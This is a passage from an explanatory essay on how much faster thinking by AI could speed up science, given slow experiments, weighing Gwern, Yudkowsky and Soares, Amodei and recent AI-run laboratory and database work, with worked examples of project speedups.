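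Laboratories can also check the process itself. According to MIT, CRESt uses cameras and a vision-language model to watch its experiments and suggest corrections. The Sandia team tested its software on problems with known answers. Desai reports in *AutoSciLab* that the software rediscovered the laws of projectile motion and the behavior of a standard model of magnetism. A system that fails such a test is not ready for an open question, though one that passes can still go wrong when nobody knows what the answer should look like.

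Novelty is especially hard to check automatically because software can only compare a material with the records it has. The Materials Project contains no disordered compounds, and the main database of known crystals lacks many of them. One of the A-Lab's claimed successes was a magnesium copper phosphate, but a disordered form of the compound fitted the X-ray data much better. That form was missing from the crystal database, but Leeman and colleagues found it in a paper from 1990.

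## How much laboratory work more thinking can replace

People disagree about how many physical experiments a mind far faster or more capable than a human's would still have to wait for. Both sides accept Amdahl's law, so neither expects that thinking a thousand times faster would make research a thousand times faster.

### A year of thought in a day

*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, by the writer Gwern, uses a sealed room from the anime *Dragon Ball Z* in which a year passes for every day outside. People in the room therefore work 365 times as fast as everyone else.

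Gwern concludes that the room would help science surprisingly little, because researchers inside have only the supplies and data they brought. They can't order a reagent, ask a colleague or treat a patient until the door opens, and one forgotten part can waste the whole year. The room is more useful for slow physical processes that fit inside it. For example, an engineer could age a disk by 10,000 years in about 27 years outside.

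A simulated human brain running 365 times as fast would avoid most of these problems, because it could use the internet, order supplies and direct laboratory staff at any time. But the 12-hour reaction in the invented campaign would feel like six months to it. It could work on other projects while it waited and so finish more of them each year, but each reaction would still take just as long.

### Six ways to trade thought for tests

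*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* comes from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the dangers of superhuman AI. The article argues that such an AI would sometimes have to wait for experimental results, but that this would slow it down much less than most people expect. It lists six ways the AI could replace waiting with thinking.

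| Move | What it saves | Closest laboratory example |
|---|---|---|
| Reinterpret existing data | Whole experiments | A database query that settled the yeast hypothesis about proline |
| Find a faster test that is about as reliable | Time per round | Predicting battery life after 100 cycles |
| Run many quick, unreliable tests at once | Time per round | Several copies of each recipe on one plate |
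| Combine tests and untangle the results | Experiments | One flow run that covers a whole range of reaction times |
| Build faster equipment | Time per round | Spectroscopy in under a second instead of an hour |
| Build something that works whichever answer is right | The test itself | None that skips the test |

Laboratories already use the first five, so the dispute is mostly about how far a better thinker could take them.

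### Answers in old data

*If Anyone Builds It* argues that careful thinkers could have accepted Einstein's general theory of relativity before astronomers tested it by photographing a solar eclipse in 1919. The theory already explained a drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong.

Old data can settle a question only if the competing explanations predict different data. Bayes' rule makes this precise for two explanations, A and B:

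**odds of A over B, after the data = odds before × (probability of the data under A / probability of the data under B)**

If two hypotheses give the existing data the same probability, their likelihood ratio is 1, and further analysis of those data can't favor either. Data on Mercury's orbit could distinguish Einstein's theory from Newton's because the two theories predicted different orbits. But more analysis of the A-Lab's X-ray scans could not show whether one of its compounds was ordered, because the scans did not include the peak that would have revealed the ordering.

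A 2026 search of DNA databases is a good test of how much existing data can provide. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues at Anthropic explain that biologists usually search such databases with programs that look for features chosen in advance and so miss anything unexpected. Experts can't keep up either, because the databases double in size every four years. The researchers therefore asked agents running the company's model Claude Mythos 5 to look for new systems involving reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

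*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes a search that AI agents ran for 21.5 hours without human input. From 1.9 billion protein clusters, the agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes they were looking for and sent 19 reports to people. One report came from an agent that noticed a repeating pattern in the DNA next to an unusual enzyme. The DNA belonged to viruses that infect bacteria, and the pattern resembled CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

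Previously published measurements also helped with the follow-up. They showed that in one of these viruses, short RNAs copied from the repeats made up as much as 8% of its RNA 15 minutes after infection. But the researchers had not shown that the enzyme was active. Its function was still unknown on October 8, when Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026) reported that Anthropic was trying to determine it in the laboratory.

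Less than a day of computation found a promising candidate, but more than two weeks after the announcement nobody at the company knew what it did. Known systems with similar features cut, copy or paste DNA, which suggests hypotheses about its function. Choosing between them takes experiments, because the DNA sequence alone doesn't show what the enzyme does in a living cell.

Biologists also dispute the credit. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports one biologist's objection that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen says his team had already found the pattern, and he wondered whether Anthropic had learned of it from his conversations with Claude. Anthropic denies this. If it were true, the search would be weaker evidence of how quickly an AI can find such a system by itself.

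Data are most useful when a model can learn a general rule from them, as in protein design. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes how language models designed small proteins that bind tightly to a target, a task that used to take engineers months per target. The models had up to 12,500 hours of chip time in a 48-hour session, equivalent to about 260 chips running nonstop. They produced working proteins and in some cases beat human experts. Computation replaced months of design work, but laboratory tests were still needed to show which designs worked.

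### Many weak tests, or several in one

Suppose a quick test is right 70% of the time. If its errors are independent, a laboratory can run 21 copies at once and take the majority answer, which is right about 97% of the time. But if the test always gives the wrong answer for the same 30% of samples, the majority of 21 copies is still right only 70% of the time.

The cheapest recipe from the Ginkgo project did far better in tubes than in small wells, and testing it in more wells would not have revealed the difference. A good thinker could help by finding several quick tests that fail for different reasons.

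Combining tests can save many experiments. Suppose a chemist wants to know how each of seven ingredients changes a yield. Testing them one at a time, with four wells for each ingredient and four with none of them, takes 32 wells. A Plackett–Burman design gets equally precise estimates from eight wells. Each ingredient goes into four of the eight, and each pair appears together in exactly two. An ingredient's estimated effect is the average yield of the four wells that contain it minus the average of the other four.

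This works only if the effects are additive. If two ingredients help only when combined, the eight results can't distinguish that from the effect of a third ingredient, however long someone studies them. A capable thinker could work out which extra wells would distinguish the two explanations, but the laboratory would still have to run them.

### Better equipment and several answers at once

*If Anyone Builds It* cites the Human Genome Project as an example of people steadily removing bottlenecks. The project finished in 13 years instead of the planned 15, and researchers did most of the mapping in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. This shows how much tools can matter late in a project, but the whole project was only about 1.15 times as fast as planned.

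The supplement also suggests replacing many separate drug orders with one bacterium that makes all the drugs, and building bacteria that take instructions by radio. It cites no laboratory demonstration of either.

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) described a more ambitious version, in which an AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the proteins to build molecular factories. How long this takes depends on how many orders must follow one another. At 72 hours each, five orders would take 15 days and 100 would take about ten months. Nobody knows which number of orders is closer to what would be needed. Yudkowsky presented this as one of three scenarios, and in the most pessimistic one, each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing.

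An engineer can also skip a test by building something that works whatever the result would have been. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, GPS satellites carried two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't. This is practical when there are only a few possible answers. If a device has three uncertain parts with ten options each, there are 1,000 combinations to cover, and they wouldn't include an answer nobody expected.

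A laboratory can try several candidates at once, as the A-Lab does when it proposes up to five recipes for a material. This saves rounds of waiting, but the laboratory still has to make and measure the samples.

### Why tenfold and not a hundredfold

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes an intermediate position in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses that they could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in five to ten years.

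He expects other things to limit them at first, including the speed of physical processes, missing data, human institutions and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Some systems are also chaotic, so small errors in measuring their starting state grow quickly. If the errors double every day, measuring the starting state 1,000 times more accurately extends a useful forecast by only about ten days.

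Amodei argues that a tenfold speedup is possible because a few discoveries, mostly new tools, drive more than half of the progress in biology. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than the number of experiments. Many of the discoveries could also have come earlier. Biologists knew about CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize it could edit genes.

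The CRISPR example is persuasive but chosen with hindsight. Other ideas from the 1980s may have looked just as promising and failed in the laboratory. A fast thinker would have had to test many such ideas to find the one that worked.

Amodei doubts that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time. But he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years. These views are consistent because laboratories can work on many independent questions at once, even if each question still takes years to answer.

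Amodei keeps the same definition of such an AI in a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. By the time of an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he thought such an AI was only a few years away. Anthropic has begun to act on his view of biology. Its *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) links to his essay and says the company formed a biology research group in spring 2026 and had to build its own laboratory.

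### Ideas, data and the cost of checking

Andrew Beam, chief technology officer of the start-up Lila Sciences, told Scientific American that most Nobel-level discoveries are "intelligence-limited" rather than limited by the number of experiments. He said that most Nobel Prizes in biology went to people who connected separate areas of the field, and that running more experiments might produce a slightly better drug but not the next breakthrough.

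Lila has a commercial interest in this idea, since it builds AI for scientific reasoning. Looking only at prizewinning work also leaves out elegant ideas that experiments disproved. Still, Beam may be right that insight is scarce, even if confirming an insight takes years.

Brad Ringeisen, who directs the Innovative Genomics Institute, is more concerned about data and models of disease. He told Scientific American that "we fail 90 percent of the time" and that a more precise model of disease could lower that rate. He also worries that researchers will train AI on whatever data they can find because improving the data costs more. His example of success is AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and learned from a large, carefully curated dataset. AlphaFold supports both views, because computation replaced many measurements, but only after laboratories had made many others.

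Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, a response to Amodei, also calls for faster experiments and better measuring tools. Even in *E. coli*, the most widely studied microbe, hundreds of genes have unknown functions.

Using existing data can be difficult too. In a test described by Anthropic, AI agents had to retrieve virus sequences from a public database. Even the strongest models weren't consistently accurate enough, but accuracy rose to nearly 100% when the researchers added a program that retrieves the data by a fixed procedure.

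The best recent case for skepticism is in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026). Fang, Zitnik and colleagues point out that a computer can check a mathematical result with almost no effort, so an AI can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the ones that work. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, so an AI that learns from these tests gets little feedback, and gets it late. They still expect AI to help, but they don't think its recent success in mathematics will carry over to biomedicine unless laboratories can run the whole cycle of hypothesis, test and revision. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* also reports that most recent AI discoveries have come in areas where checking is relatively fast.

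This is a strong argument against predicting laboratory progress from mathematics, but a weaker one against Amodei's tenfold estimate, which already allows for slow experiments.

### An invented 24-month project

Suppose a company wants a new coating. It expects to spend 12 months searching for a recipe and 12 months on everything else: five on setup, three on scaling up production and four on durability tests. If better AI makes the search 100 times faster, the search takes less than four days. The project still takes a little over 12 months, so it is only about twice as fast.

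The result depends heavily on how much of the project is search.

| Months of search, out of 24 | Total with a search 100 times faster | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18.1 months | 1.3 |
| 12 | 12.1 months | 2.0 |
| 18 | 6.2 months | 3.9 |
| 23 | 1.2 months | 19.5 |

A hundredfold faster search is a generous assumption. If each round takes 18 hours, the company has time for only four rounds. Four rounds might be enough if each tests a large batch, but not if each experiment depends on the previous one.

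Because the company can reuse its setup, its second project takes about seven months, compared with 19 if the search were still slow, a speedup of 2.7. If an early prediction cut the durability test from four months to 12 days, the first project would take 8.5 months. To finish it in a tenth of the original 24 months, the company would have to make everything outside the search more than five times faster.

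Running projects side by side brings a much larger gain. Suppose the company searches for ten coatings one after another but scales up and tests each as soon as its search ends. With slow searches, all ten take 132 months. With fast searches they take just over 13, so the company develops coatings ten times as fast, although the first coating still takes more than 12 months. This is Amodei's distinction on a small scale. The calculation assumes that the company has enough equipment and staff to test several coatings at once. If each search had to wait for the previous coating's durability results, the speedup would be only about 2.6.

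Better judgment could matter as much as speed. Suppose nine out of ten recipes fail the durability test, and each failure sends the company back to the search. With fast searches and a single setup, the company needs ten attempts on average, or 76 months. If a better understanding of coatings cut the failure rate to one in two, the average would fall to 19 months, a quarter of the time, even though each test would take as long as before. Ringeisen hopes for a similar gain from better models of disease.

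### What would still take time

Some experiments depend on processes that more thinking can't speed up. A bacterium that divides every 20 minutes, for example, takes about ten hours to grow from one cell to a billion. Starting with 1,000 cells saves more than three hours, but the cells still divide at the same rate. Researchers can sometimes use a different process. Amodei suggests that AI could help them develop ways to learn from cells in a dish what they now have to learn from live animals. Such delays may therefore be nearly fixed for the first project but shrink over several years as researchers develop new methods.

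Planning can considerably shorten delays in getting materials. If a laboratory may need any of five genes next week, it can order all five now, at five times the cost of one, and wait for one delivery instead of several. It can also look for recipes that use what it has in stock. Incubation probably took up only a small part of the Ginkgo project's six months, so organization can affect a project's length more than chemistry does. But planning can't eliminate the time it takes to make and ship a new ingredient.

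The smaller an effect is relative to the noise in the data, the more measurements are needed to detect it. Suppose half of patients recover without a drug. If the drug raises this to 55%, a trial needs about 1,560 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the drug raises recovery to 90%, about 20 per group are enough. Amodei argues that many clinical trials are slow because the drugs barely work. Better thinking could shorten trials by finding stronger drugs or less noisy measurements, but it can't reveal a small effect in data that are too noisy.

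More thinking could help a great deal when researchers have overlooked a possibility, such as using CRISPR for gene editing. It helps much less when testing one candidate reveals nothing about the others. If 10,000 catalysts were unrelated in this way, even a perfect reasoner could do no better than test them in any order. Researchers often don't know which kind of problem they have until they have run some experiments.

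An AI could shorten final validation by planning the tests early, running them in parallel and stopping quickly when a product clearly fails. Approval can also be faster when a treatment works very well. COVID vaccines took nine months by Amodei's count, and he thinks about two would have been enough. The hardest cases are effects that appear late. To find a harm that takes five years to develop, researchers must either wait five years or rely on an early warning sign. They still need five years of follow-up on some patients to know whether that sign is reliable.
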